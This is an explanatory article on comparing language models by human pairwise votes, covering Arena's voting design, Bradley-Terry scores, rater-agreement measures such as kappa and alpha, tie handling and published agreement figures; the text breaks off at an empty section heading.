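# Comparing two strong language models by human vote: rater agreement, ties and the number of votes needed

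## How people compare two model answers, and what a score gap means

A language model is a program that writes text in reply to a written request, called a prompt. A computer can check some replies, such as the answer to a sum or code that can be tested. A letter to a landlord or an explanation of inflation for a ten-year-old has no answer key, so developers and researchers ask people to judge. They usually use pairwise comparison, in which a person, called the rater, sees two answers to the same prompt and says which is better. The rater may be a paid annotator, a subject expert or an anonymous visitor to a website.

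One rater's seven out of ten may be another's nine, and asking raters to choose between two answers avoids this problem. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain that they built their public voting site around pairs because they could not hold so many users to one grading standard. But a vote for answer A over answer B doesn't show how much better A is, or whether either answer was useful.

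### One comparison from start to finish

The site that Chiang and colleagues describe opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and is now called Arena. Visitors write their own prompts. The site sends each prompt to two models and shows the answers side by side without the models' names. In the 2024 design, a visitor could vote for either answer, "tie" or "both are bad", or keep chatting with both models and vote after a later turn. After the vote, the site reveals which models wrote the answers and, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, picks new models for the next response.

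A decisive vote picks one answer over the other. A tie is a vote that neither is better, and the tie rate is the share of all votes that are ties. "Both are bad" votes also pick no winner, so a tie rate is hard to interpret unless it is clear whether those votes are included. A tied rank on a leaderboard means that the votes so far are not enough to separate two models' scores, which can happen even if every vote was decisive. Arena now shows a "rank spread", the best and worst rank a model could have given the uncertainty in all the scores.

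The models' names stay hidden so that people judge the answer and not the brand. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the official rankings count only votes cast before the voter knows the names, and they exclude votes from the mode where visitors choose the two models themselves. An answer may still contain the name of its own model or maker, so Chiang and colleagues used a keyword filter to remove such conversations.

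Position on the screen also affects votes. Since March 2026 Arena has turned a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons of two randomly picked models, and since May it has counted those votes. The *Leaderboard Changelog* entry on this change lists two biases in the new votes, one towards the answer on the left and one towards models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena corrects for both in its scoring. Someone running a private comparison can deal with the first more simply by tossing a coin to decide which model goes on the left.

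Each visitor to Arena normally writes a new prompt and votes on the answers alone, so each pair of answers gets only one vote. One vote is not enough to tell whether a second person would have agreed. A company that pays its raters can send the same pair to several of them to see whether they agree.

### Training data and leaderboards

Developers collect pairwise votes into preference datasets for training language models. Engineers typically first train a reward model, a program that predicts which of two answers a rater would prefer, and then adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model rates more highly. Chiang and colleagues compare three such datasets. The AI company Anthropic's HH dataset had 338,704 conversations from 143 people, or nearly 2,400 each. OpenAssistant, an open project, had 66,497 from 13,500 people. Arena had 243,329 by January 2024, from about 90,000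 people, or fewer than three each. A small staff of raters is easier to train and check for consistency than a crowd, but each rater's tastes have more influence on the result. Answers averaged 79 tokens (words or pieces of words) in Anthropic's dataset and 269 in Arena's, so an Arena voter had more than three times as much to read.

The other use is the public leaderboard, which ranks models by how often people prefer their answers. The two uses have begun to merge. Arena, then called LMArena, told its voters in 2025 that their preferences had already changed how developers train models and which ones they release. In July 2026, according to its *Product Changelog*, Arena added a ranking produced by reward models built from its users' votes. If raters share a bias, such as favoring long answers, that bias can therefore end up in the ranking, in the automatic judge and in the next generation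 of models.

Arena's results appear under several names because it has been renamed more than once. It began as a doctoral research project at UC Berkeley, within the research collective LMSYS. *Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) published the first leaderboard on 3 May 2023, with nine models and about 4,700 votes. The site moved to its own address, lmarena.ai, in September 2024 (LMSYS, *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena*, 2024). In May 2025 it relaunched as LMArena, by then a company with $100 million from investors, and on 28 January 2026 it became Arena, having "outgrown the 'LM'". By the end of June 2026 it claimed more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes. The company sells evaluations to businesses, including the laboratories whose models it ranks.

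### From votes to points

To turn votes into a ranking, Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model for paired contests that dates from 1952. It gives each language model a single number, its strength, and predicts from the difference between two strengths how often one will beat the other. Arena's unit is the point. If model A has a score of a points and model B a score of b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(a − b)/400))

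When two models have equal scores, the exponent is zero and the win probability is one half. A lead of 400 points gives a win probability of 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 91%. The gaps that matter between strong models are much smaller than 400 points.

| Gap in points | Predicted win rate of the stronger model | Wins minus losses in 1,000 votes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51.4% | 29 |
| 20 | 52.9% | 58 |
| 50 | 57.1% | 143 |
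| 100 | 64.0% | 280 |

In this range, each point of lead adds about 0.14 percentage points to a model's win rate. With a 10-point lead, people pick the leader about 51 times in 100 and the other model 49 times.

A score of 1,500 is meaningful only in comparison with other scores from the same table, because adding 200 to every score would change no prediction. The software finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. It uses all the pairs at once, so it can predict a win rate for two models that were never compared directly, from their results against shared opponents. It also needs a rule for ties; in 2023 LMSYS counted a tie as half a win and half a loss, so the percentages above are the share of wins plus half the share of ties.

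Arena originally used a different method, the Elo system from chess, and people still speak of "Arena Elo". Elo updates both players' ratings after every game, so recent games count more, which suits chess players because their skill changes. In *Chatbot Arena*, a December 2023 post, the LMSYS team explained why it was switching. It had the full record of votes, and most language models do not change after release, so the order of the votes should not matter. Elo had also produced unstable ratings.

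Because the new method assumes that a model doesn't change, Arena separated two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 that it had been counting as one model. The older version scored 1201 and the newer 1152, a gap that predicts a 57% win rate for the older. The team could not tell whether people preferred the older version or whether the visitors and their prompts had changed in the meantime, so it put the older version back on the site to collect new votes. Anyone running a comparison should record the exact version of each model and be wary of comparing votes from different months.

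Statisticians, including Chiang and colleagues, usually write the Bradley-Terry model with the constant e in place of 10. Strengths in that form are converted to Arena points by multiplying by 400/ln 10, about 173.7, and adding 1,000. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, by Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, describes the conversion as multiplying by 400 and adding 1,000, which is correct only if the strengths are already in base-10 units. Arena's code, as reproduced in *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024), does use base 10. Someone who multiplies e-based strengths by 400 and then applies the formula above will take a 64% win rate for 79%. It is also sensible to check the base on other leaderboards that convert Bradley-Terry strengths to an Elo-like scale, such as that of the data company Scale AI.

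Zheng and colleagues found that a single rating per model predicted the head-to-head results "relatively well" on the first leaderboard. The fit can be looser among closer models. In a grid of results from early 2024 that Chiang and colleagues published, GPT-4-0613 and Mistral Medium split their votes evenly, and so did Mistral Medium and Claude 2.1. Under the rating formula, GPT-4-0613 and Claude 2.1 should then have been even too, but GPT-4-0613 won 59% of the time. Chance may account for part of this, since the two even results rest on 566 and 382 votes. The models may also be good at different things, in which case no single score per model can get every pair right. Anyone choosing between two particular models should look at their direct results as well as the gap between their scores, if there are enough direct votes.

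### Why strong answers should be harder to tell apart

The top and bottom models on the first leaderboard were 311 points apart, so the better one should win about 86% of the time. With a gap that large, a rater often needs no special skill to pick the better answer, because the weaker one misses the question, contradicts itself or gets a well-known fact wrong.

When both models are good enough that such mistakes are rare, the remaining differences are either matters of taste or style, over which sensible people can disagree indefinitely, or real errors that take expertise or an hour of checking to find. For example, two answers to a question about a medicine may both be fluent and on topic. One is shorter, and the other has headings and a friendlier opening but gets an interaction with a second drug wrong. A pharmacist would see the error, but most people would not. Raters who miss it will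 vote on style or call a tie, so their votes won't reflect accuracy, which the developer most wanted to measure.

If this is right, then as models get better, raters should agree with each other less often, ties should become more common, and scores at the top should bunch together. This is a hypothesis, and there are reasons to doubt it. The Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the gap between two models' scores, not on how good the models are, so two poor models with equal scores are as hard to separate, on average, as two excellent ones. People may also ask better models harder questions, which brings visible errors back. And the three effects need not occur together. If model A plainly wins every coding prompt and model B plainly wins every writing prompt, and there are equally many of each, their scores will be level even though every rater agrees on every pair and nobody votes for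 a tie.

Arena's conduct is consistent with the hypothesis. The company promotes its set of expert prompts as "a great way to differentiate between frontier models" (LMArena), which would make little sense if everyday prompts worked equally well. In July 2026 it began to rank models by factual accuracy as well as preference, presumably because people sometimes vote for an answer that is not true. But Arena is describing its own products, so evidence on the hypothesis has to come from measured agreement, tie rates and scores.

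### What a person running a comparison has to do

1. Give some of the pairs to two or more raters and measure how often they agree, allowing for the agreement that random voting would produce.
2. Compare that figure with published ones for similar prompts and raters, since a low figure may be normal for the task.
3. Decide whether the ballot offers a tie, and whether "both good" and "both bad" are separate choices, then report the tie rate accordingly.
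4. Turn the votes into scores with a stated rule for ties.
5. Calculate how many votes it takes to detect the smallest gap that would matter. This belongs before the collection of votes, though it depends on the expected tie rate.
6. Fit the scores again with the length and formatting of the answers in the model, to see how much of a lead comes from style.
7. Set the gap beside the gaps between leading models on public leaderboards, to judge whether it is large by current standards.
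8. Check whether a small lead could be the product of chance, or of picking the best of many results.
9. If no lead appears, find out whether the answers are equally good or whether the raters missed a difference.
10. Where raters may have missed something, choose harder prompts or more expert raters and collect votes again.

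## Measuring how often raters agree

Measuring agreement requires extra votes on the same pairs, from raters who have not seen the earlier verdicts. An extra vote usually improves the ranking of the models less than a vote on a new prompt does, so it makes sense to collect extra votes on only some of the pairs.

### Which pairs get extra votes, and from whom

In a comparison of 2,000 pairs, sending 200 to a second rater adds 10% to the cost. If the true agreement is 70%, the agreement measured on 200 pairs will usually be within about 6 percentage points of it (a 95% interval). The margin is about 9 points with 100 pairs and 4.5 with 400. So 200 pairs are enough to tell 60% from 75%, but far too few to tell 70% from 73%. The pairs should be drawn at random from the whole set. If someone picks the hard prompts, or the pairs whose answers differ most, the result applies only to those.

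Published designs differ mainly in how much the raters overlap. In *PairPref*, a test of whether AI assistants know when to apply a user's remembered preference, Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026) had two people independently check 200 sampled test items. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), a study of how alike model answers are, divided 90 pairs of answers among eight people so that exactly three saw each pair, or 33 or 34 pairs per person. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had five experts compare the same 612 pairs of Chinese paintings. Having all five experts judge every pair makes it easy to see which one disagrees with the rest, but it takes five times as many votes as having one expert judge each pair. With only two raters, one careless person can lower the measured agreement, and you can't tell from the votes which of the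 two it was. Three votes per pair from a rotating group is a sensible compromise.

The same votes also give different percentages depending on how agreement is measured. Percent agreement normally means the share of pairs on which two raters give the same verdict, averaged over all combinations of two raters if there are more than two. Comparing each rater with the majority gives a higher number, because the rater's own vote counts towards the majority. With three raters and a forced choice (no tie option), the share of votes that match the majority is always exactly halfway between the rater-to-rater figure and 100%. If the rater-to-rater figure is 60%, for example, 80% of votes match the majority. Three people voting by coin toss would match their own majority 75% of the time. Zhao and colleagues found that their experts' individual rankings matched a group consensus on about 79% of pairs,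 but the consensus included each expert's own judgments, so that 79% isn't comparable with a rater-to-rater figure. Comparing each rater with the majority of the others avoids this problem.

The share of unanimous votes is a different measure from the rate at which two raters agree. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), three people compared 100 pairs on a ballot with two kinds of tie. They were unanimous on 70 pairs, split two to one on 25 and split three ways on 5. In a two-to-one split, one of the three possible pairings of raters agrees, so the average agreement between two raters is 70 + 25/3, or about 78%. A report could accurately give either 70% or 78% as the agreement rate for these votes.

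When a question has a right answer that ordinary raters may miss, it is better to compare a rater's votes with an expert's. If the expert were always right, the rate of agreement would be the rater's accuracy. Experts make mistakes, so it is worth having a second expert judge some of the same pairs.

### Percent agreement, kappa and alpha

The table below shows invented verdicts from two raters on the same 100 pairs. The ballot has a tie option but no separate "both bad" option.

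| | Rater 2: A | Rater 2: B | Rater 2: tie | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: A | 22 | 6 | 7 | 35 |
| Rater 1: B | 6 | 22 | 7 | 35 |
| Rater 1: tie | 7 | 7 | 16 | 30 |
| Total | 35 | 35 | 30 | 100 |

The raters agree on 22 + 22 + 16 = 60 pairs, so percent agreement is 60%. If both voted at random in their 35/35/30 proportions, without reading the answers, they would still agree on 33.5% of the pairs. They would both pick A on 0.35 × 0.35 of the pairs, both pick B on the same share, and both call a tie on 0.30 × 0.30.

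Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, measures how far the raters got from that chance level towards perfect agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.60 − 0.335) / (1 − 0.335), or 0.40. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means the raters agree less often than expected by chance.

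Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, calculates the disagreement expected by chance by pooling all raters' votes. In the example, the pool holds 200 votes: 70 for A, 70 for B and 60 ties. Two votes drawn from it without replacement will differ 66.8% of the time. Observed disagreement is 40%, so alpha is 1 − 0.40/0.668, again 0.40.

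In practice, kappa and alpha differ mainly in the data they can handle. Cohen's kappa requires two raters who have judged the same pairs. Fleiss' kappa allows more raters but needs the same number of votes on every pair. Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing votes, though pairs with a single vote drop out of the calculation. It is therefore the easiest choice when the group of raters changes. Even with two raters and no missing votes, alpha and Cohen's kappa can differ. They are 0.402 and 0.398 in the example, and the gap can be larger when the raters use the options in different proportions. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to these measures, therefore goes a little too far in describing them as mathematically equivalent in this case.

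Suppose rater 1 calls a tie on 10 of the 100 pairs and rater 2 on 50, and each splits the remaining votes evenly between A and B. Suppose also that they never pick opposite winners, so in all 40 disagreements one calls a tie and the other picks a winner. Percent agreement is still 60% and alpha is still 0.40, while Cohen's kappa rises to 0.45. Yet these raters are much closer in opinion than those in the table, who picked opposite winners on 12 pairs.

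Alpha can treat the verdicts as a scale running A, tie, B, and count a disagreement between A and B as worse than one between A and a tie. If the penalty is the square of the distance, an A-against-B disagreement counts four times as much. Alpha is then 0.46 for the raters in the table and 0.72 for the pair who never pick opposite winners. A published alpha is hard to interpret without its distance rule, because the same data can give different values under different rules. In one of Krippendorff's examples, alpha is 0.743 when the categories are treated as names and 0.849 when they are treated as evenly spaced numbers.

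All of these figures also need a confidence interval, which James recommends reporting routinely. The usual method is to resample the pairs at random with replacement, keeping all the votes on a pair together, recalculate the figure, and repeat this a few thousand times. The interval can be wide. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) gives a Fleiss' kappa of 0.421 for raters choosing between answers, with a 95% interval from 0.335 to 0.505.

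### Why percentages from different ballots don't compare

On a forced-choice ballot where raters use both options equally, chance agreement is 0.5² + 0.5², or 50%. On the three-option ballot above, it was 33.5%. So 60% agreement gives a kappa of 0.20 on the forced-choice ballot and 0.40 on the three-option ballot. Forced-choice raters would have to agree 70% of the time to reach a kappa of 0.40.

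Handling of ties matters just as much within one set of votes. If an analyst drops every pair in the table that either rater called a tie, 56 pairs remain, and the raters agree on 44 of them (79%). If the ballot had instead forced a choice, and each would-be tie voter had tossed a coin, agreement would have been about 66%. The same opinions could therefore produce an agreement rate of 60%, 66% or 79%. Kappa also varies, at 0.40, 0.32 and 0.57 respectively. Chance correction usefully gives every ballot the same zero point, but someone comparing two studies still has to check that they recorded ties in the same way.

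Kappa can be low even when raters usually agree, if they use one option far more than the others. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, annotators also answered a yes-or-no question about whether an answer was complete, and said yes only 11.8% of the time. Kappa was 0.411, which looks mediocre. These two figures imply that the raters gave the same reply about 88% of the time, but that two people who both say no that often would match on 79% of cases by chance. Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, was 0.846 on the same replies.

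If one rater votes "no" on all 200 items and the other on 199, they agree on 99.5% of items, but kappa is zero. Lu and colleagues report nearly the same raw agreement, 99.25%, with a kappa of 0.985, which corresponds to chance agreement of 50%.

This problem is smaller when two strong models compete, because neither wins by much. Even if one model wins 57% of decisive votes, chance agreement rises only from 50% to 51%. The problem can return if the ballot has an option that hardly anyone uses, such as "both bad". The safest approach is to report the percentage agreement, the share of votes each option received, and one chance-corrected coefficient.

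A common scale from 1977 labels a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", but its makers chose the cut-offs by judgment, and James notes that not all researchers accept such thresholds. Researchers who classify texts often want an alpha of at least 0.80, because each text may get only one person's label. A comparison of two models averages many votes, so a kappa of 0.3 is tolerable if there are enough votes. The gain from averaging can be large. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, a single annotator's grades on a 0-to-4 scale had an alpha of 0.571, while the average grade of a panel had a reliability of 0.802 on a related measure.

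### From agreement to the accuracy of one rater

A percentage such as 60% sounds close to a coin toss, but it is compatible with fairly competent raters. Assume that one answer in every pair really is better, that there are no ties, and that each rater independently picks the better answer with probability p. Two raters agree if both are right, which happens with probability p × p, or if both are wrong, which happens with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p). So

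agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving for p gives p = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2. Under the same assumptions, and with the better answer equally likely to be on the left or the right, kappa is 2 × agreement − 1.

| Agreement between two raters | Kappa | Implied accuracy of one rater |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.10 | 66% |
| 60% | 0.20 | 72% |
| 70% | 0.40 | 82% |
| 75% | 0.50 | 85% |
| 90% | 0.80 | 95% |

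Accuracy is higher than agreement because two raters disagree when just one of them is wrong. If the assumptions hold, taking the majority vote of a few raters also gives more accurate verdicts. Three raters who are each right 72% of the time produce a correct majority about 81% of the time, and five produce one about 87% of the time.

These assumptions often don't hold, most seriously when raters differ in taste. Suppose 72% of raters like short answers, 28% like long ones, and all of them always vote that way. Two raters picked at random will agree on 0.72² + 0.28² of the pairs, or about 60%, the same as for raters who are each right 72% of the time. But here nobody has made an error, and there is no better answer for a majority to find. Adding raters only gives a more exact estimate of how many people like short answers. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) uses "variation"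 rather than "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all hold.

The formula also goes wrong when pairs differ in difficulty. If everyone gets half the pairs right and tosses a coin on the other half, agreement is 75% and the formula gives an accuracy of 85%, while the true average is 75%. For a mixed set of prompts it is therefore best to treat the implied accuracy as an upper limit. (Raters of very unequal skill push the error the other way.)

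Shared mistakes are harder to detect. Accuracies of 28% and 72% both produce 60% agreement, so the votes alone are not enough to tell whether raters are usually right or usually wrong together. If most people prefer a confident tone and miss the same factual error, they will agree often and the formula will make them look accurate. James draws the standard distinction between reliability, meaning that raters are consistent, and validity, meaning that they are measuring the right thing. Checking validity requires outside evidence, such as an expert's verdict or a fact check.

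### Asking the same rater twice

Having raters judge the same pair again at a later date helps to separate error from taste. Test-retest agreement is how often a rater gives the same verdict both times. The error-prone raters above would match their own earlier verdicts only 60% of the time, no more often than they match each other, while the raters with fixed tastes would match their own every time. If people agree with themselves much more than with others, much of the disagreement between them comes from stable preferences. If both figures are low, the raters are careless or the difference between the answers is too small for them to judge consistently.

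In a small example from October 2026, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 87 people compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, one written with access to facts about their lives and one without. A second rater could not have known what the user wanted, so comparing verdicts between people made little sense. The researchers instead asked ten participants to judge the same stored answers again three days later, with their earlier choices hidden. The ballot had five options, from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better".

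Raters favored the same answer both times in 51 of 75 repeated comparisons (68.0%). The rate was 73.9% (34 of 46) when the original verdict was "much better" and 58.6% (17 of 29) when it was "slightly better". None of the original verdicts was a tie, but a repeat verdict of "about the same" counted as a change. In the main dataset, 18% of votes were ties. Someone voting at random the second time, with ties at that rate, would have matched the original side only about 41% of the time, so the chance level to compare with 58.6% is 41% rather than 50%.

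This sample is too small to support firm conclusions. Treating the 75 comparisons as independent, the 95% interval for the overall figure runs from about 57% to 78%, and the true interval is wider because all the comparisons came from ten people. The gap between "much" and "slightly" is in the expected direction, but with 46 and 29 comparisons it could easily be luck. The sample also favored consistency, because the researchers had used a language model to screen each person's 100 candidate questions and kept the 15 whose two answers differed most in substance. Ordinary pairs from two strong models could well produce less stable verdicts.

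The researchers nevertheless acted on the result and tested their automatic preference predictor only on the "much better" verdicts. They describe its 72.8% accuracy as approaching the 73.9% test-retest figure. That comparison understates the room for improvement. A repeat vote contains its own error, so two votes from one person match less often than either matches what that person actually prefers. Putting 73.9% into the formula above gives an estimate of about 85% for the share of votes that a predictor would match if it knew each person's real preference.

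An ordinary rating job can include a basic version of this check. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, each annotator saw three earlier pairs again, at least 12 items later and with the left and right answers swapped. Each annotator also saw two pairs in which both answers were identical. Without the swap, a rater who always favors the left-hand answer would look perfectly consistent. A repeat in the same session partly tests memory, so a gap of several days is better when the same raters are still available.

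## What agreement published datasets report, and when it falls

Researchers often quote 60 to 75% as the usual range of agreement among people choosing between two model answers, so a company that measures 68% among its raters is within that range. *TaP* (Jin, Shen and colleagues, 2025), which describes a method for generating Chinese preference data, cites the range as common in earlier work.

### Agreement figures from 2020 to 2026

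A few early projects reported agreement rates from about 63% to 81%. In OpenAI's 2020 work on summaries, hired labelers picked the same summary as the company's researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers matched each other 73% of the time. For InstructGPT, the 2022 model that preceded ChatGPT, the labelers who produced the training data agreed with each other on about 73% of pairs, and a separate group who produced none of it agreed on about 77%. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers behind the HH dataset on only about 63%. For MT-Bench, a 2023 set of 80 test questions from the LMSYS team, two human judges agreed 63% of the time with ties counted and 81% with ties excluded.

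Arena's voters are anonymous, so Chiang and colleagues compared their votes with those of experts, who were graduate students at Berkeley. Two students judged 160 battles from each of two pairings of models without seeing the models' names. They looked up facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each battle. A voter's choice matched an expert's 73% to 83% of the time.

Cohere had professional annotators compare answers from its multilingual model Aya with those of other models. They could choose either answer, "both good" or "both bad". In five languages, Cohere had the first 100 prompts judged again. The two sets of verdicts agreed on 67.4% of pairs on average, with a kappa of 0.38. Agreement ranged from 57% in Serbian to 77% in Russian.

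The more recent figures are further apart. Jin and colleagues had three PhD students compare 300 pairs of Chinese answers on a ballot with a tie option, and any two of the students agreed on 77% to 80% of pairs. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) hired five experts to judge long reports that six "deep research" systems wrote on scientific questions. These systems search the literature and write up what they find with citations. The experts read three reports at a time and gave them gold, silver and bronze medals, with ties allowed. Each set of three took 45 to 50 minutes, and the experts agreed with each other 55% of the time.

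| Work | Raters, pairs and ballot | Agreement between two raters |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summaries, 2020 | Researchers with each other | 73% |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Training labelers; separate group | 73%; 77% |
| Anthropic HH, 2022 | Researchers with crowdworkers | 63% |
| MT-Bench, 2023 | Human judges; ties counted, then dropped | 63%; 81% |
| Chiang and colleagues, 2024 | Arena visitor with expert, 160 battles per pairing | 73% to 83% |
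| Chiang and colleagues, 2024 | Two experts, same battles | 79%; 90% |
| Aya, 2024 | Professional annotators, 100 prompts in each of five languages, two kinds of tie | 67% |
| Jin and colleagues, 2025 | Three PhD students, 300 pairs, tie option | 77% to 80% |
| Cognitive pairwise training, 2026 | Three people, 100 pairs, two kinds of tie | 78% |
| Hwang and colleagues, 2026 | Five experts, long reports from six systems, ties allowed | 55% |
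| *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, 2026 | Annotators of the same contest, two options | 72% |

The usual range of 60 to 75% fairly describes the middle of this table, but several figures fall outside it. Some of the high ones have an obvious explanation. MT-Bench reaches 81% only after ties are removed, and Arena's experts reached 90% on a pair in which one model was much weaker. Jin and colleagues drew answers from 65 models of very different sizes and kept five dissimilar answers per prompt, so many of their pairs probably had a clear winner. Their three raters were also PhD students with research interests in the same field and may have had similar tastes. Either factor could have raised agreement, and the votes cannot separate their effects.

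The 55% is harder to judge because its meaning depends on how often the experts called a tie. With no ties, it would give a kappa of only 0.10. If they called a fifth of comparisons a tie, chance agreement would be 36% and kappa about 0.30. Long reports also differ in many ways at once, and the experts were told to follow their own preferences. The 72% in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* is fairly stable. It stays between 70.2% and 73.8% when any one annotator is left out, so no single careless rater accounts for it.

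Some datasets also look more consistent than their raters were, because their makers removed or replaced votes. The standard release of HelpSteer2, a preference dataset from the chipmaker Nvidia, leaves out the samples on which raters disagreed most. Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2024), in *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language*, required every pair of raters in a batch to reach a kappa above 0.2 and collected the votes again if they did not. They redid 15.9% of the annotations, some because raters had failed attention checks. Such a rule removes careful raters with unusual tastes as well as careless ones. Anyone comparing their own figure with a published one should first check whether the publisher filtered on agreement.

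### The same raters with closer models

The claim that agreement falls as models improve combines two ideas, that the answers are closer in quality and that both are good. The table isn't a test of either, because the raters, prompts and ballot also change from row to row. Comparisons that change only the models are more informative.

In Arena's expert check, two experts agreed on 89.8% of battles between GPT-4-Turbo, then one of the strongest models, and Llama-2-13B, a small open model from Meta. They agreed on only 79.4% when GPT-4-Turbo faced the stronger GPT-3.5-Turbo. The 95% interval for the drop runs from roughly 3 to 18 points, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

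The drop is larger once you look at individual prompts. Against GPT-3.5-Turbo, one expert favored GPT-4-Turbo 82.5% of the time and the other 89.4%. If none of these verdicts was a tie, one expert voted against GPT-4-Turbo 28 times and the other 17 times, but they did so on the same prompt only 6 times. The experts agreed that GPT-4-Turbo was the better model but mostly disagreed about which prompts it had lost. Kappa is about 0.16 if chance means voting for GPT-4-Turbo at those overall rates on every prompt, against about 0.51 for the Llama-2-13B pairing. (That is a strict baseline, since the experts did not know which answer was GPT-4-Turbo's. With chance set at 50%, the two kappas are 0.59 and 0.80.)

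Visitors' votes showed no such drop. Their agreement with the two experts averaged 75% when the opponent was Llama-2-13B and 78% when it was GPT-3.5-Turbo. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the shortfall between visitors and experts to visitors who overlooked factual errors. The experts disagreed with each other mostly on prompts without a correct answer, where either choice was reasonable. A stronger opponent may therefore reduce agreement among careful raters but have little effect on people who miss errors anyway. These results come from two experts and two pairings, both of which GPT-4-Turbo won easily, so they are weak evidence about two models of nearly equal strength.

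In Cohere's test of Aya, the repeated verdicts in three languages compared Aya with older models (mT0 and its variant mT0x), which it beat easily. In the other two languages, they compared it with a much closer match, Aya Safe, a version of Aya with extra training to refuse harmful requests. Cohere also had GPT-4 judge the pairs and measured how often its verdicts matched the first human verdict.

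| Language | Aya compared with | Two people agree | Person and GPT-4 agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | mT0 | 67% | 61% |
| French | mT0x | 65% | 67% |
| Russian | mT0x | 77% | 60% |
| English | Aya Safe | 71% | 69% |
| Serbian | Aya Safe | 57% | 46% |

Aya's developers concluded that how close the two models were affected agreement between people less than it affected GPT-4's agreement with people. In their larger sample, with 200 prompts per comparison, GPT-4 agreed with the human verdict on an average of 77% of pairs when Aya was compared with an older model and 55% when it was compared with Aya Safe. The developers attributed the fall to GPT-4 rarely calling a tie, which the human raters did more often when the answers were close.

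The repeated verdicts support that conclusion only weakly. Averaged over languages, agreement between two people falls from 70% with the older models to 64% with Aya Safe. On the same prompts, agreement between a person and GPT-4 falls from 63% to 58%. Both falls are between 5 and 6 points, and the fall for people has a margin of error of about 8 points, so it could be zero. No language appears in both groups, so the 14-point gap between English and Serbian may reflect the raters or the quality of the Serbian answers. The Aya data do show that two people can agree on 71% of pairs, with a kappa of 0.5, when the models are nearly the same, partly because they can agree that both answers are good or both are bad.

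Hwang and colleagues support the claim more directly. Their experts agreed less about systems that were close in quality, and more when the comparison covered only three clearly different ones. They also list agreement in other tests of research reports. Agreement was 68%, 68.4% and 84% in three tests that compared three or four systems, all above the 55% they found with six systems. But another test compared seven systems and had a kappa of 0.87, higher than almost any figure for chat answers. The number of systems is a poor guide to how close they are, and differences in raters and questions between these studies could easily produce a spread of this size.

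In a looser parallel, Pauli and colleagues asked three raters per pair which of two short texts used more persuasive language, and by how much, on a six-point scale with no neutral option. One text was an original, such as a clickbait headline or a line from a political debate, and the other was a language model's rewrite of it. Over 2,697 pairs, alpha was 0.61, and it was higher when the model was told to tone the text down than when it was told to make it more persuasive. The originals came from collections of persuasive text, so toning them down probably made a more visible difference. However, raters may agree more easily on a question of style like this one than on which answer is better.

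### Ratings that bunch at the top

The comparisons above concern the gap between two models. The other half of the claim is that good answers are harder to judge than bad ones, whatever that gap. In *Generating bilingual example sentences with large language models as lexicography assistants*, Merx, Vylomova and Kurniawan (2024) had GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 write dictionary example sentences in French, Indonesian and Tetun, a language of Timor-Leste with little text online. Two native speakers of each language rated 100 sentences with their English translations, from 1 (bad) to 5 (very good). French sentences averaged 4.68, Indonesian 4.41 and Tetun 3.74.

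Krippendorff's alpha for the overall rating was 0.529 in Tetun, 0.136 in French and −0.093 in Indonesian. Merx and colleagues suggest the Tetun sentences contained more pronounced mistakes, so the ratings depended less on subtle judgment. If they are right, this supports the claim that agreement falls as quality rises.

Using the ratings as evidence for that claim has three problems. First, the raters scored items one at a time instead of choosing between two. Second, different people rated each language, so the effect of quality is mixed up with the habits of six raters. In Indonesian, one rater averaged 4.09 and the other 4.73, and that difference alone would pull alpha down. Third, the overall rating has exactly the same alpha as "translation correct" in all three languages, which may be a copying error. Tetun also has the highest alpha on the other three criteria, so the pattern doesn't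 depend on that row.

A more basic problem is that alpha, like kappa, can be low simply because raters use one option far more than the others. In French, over 95% of the ratings on each criterion were "yes". Based on the averages and t-statistics that Merx and colleagues publish, the typical gap between the two raters' scores (the root mean square) was about 0.7 points in French and 1.2 points in both Tetun and Indonesian. The French raters' scores were therefore closer together than the Tetun raters' scores, even though the French alpha was much lower.

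Alpha was also low in other datasets where raters gave similar scores. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), four raters scored how far several models had come to recognize that a simulated user was delusional. Alpha was slightly negative for the four models on which the raters agreed most, because those models never left the lowest stage. *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (2026) reports an average alpha of 0.157 for two people scoring machine-written fact-checks from 0 to 10, although their scores differed by only 0.84 points on average.

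A low alpha among excellent answers still matters when the goal is to rank them. If two raters give nearly everything a 5, and their occasional 4s fall on different items, their scores contain almost no information about which item is better. But it is misleading to say that such raters are in conflict. In a pairwise comparison, by contrast, a rater who sees no difference has to guess or, if the ballot allows it, call a tie.

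### What raters disagree about

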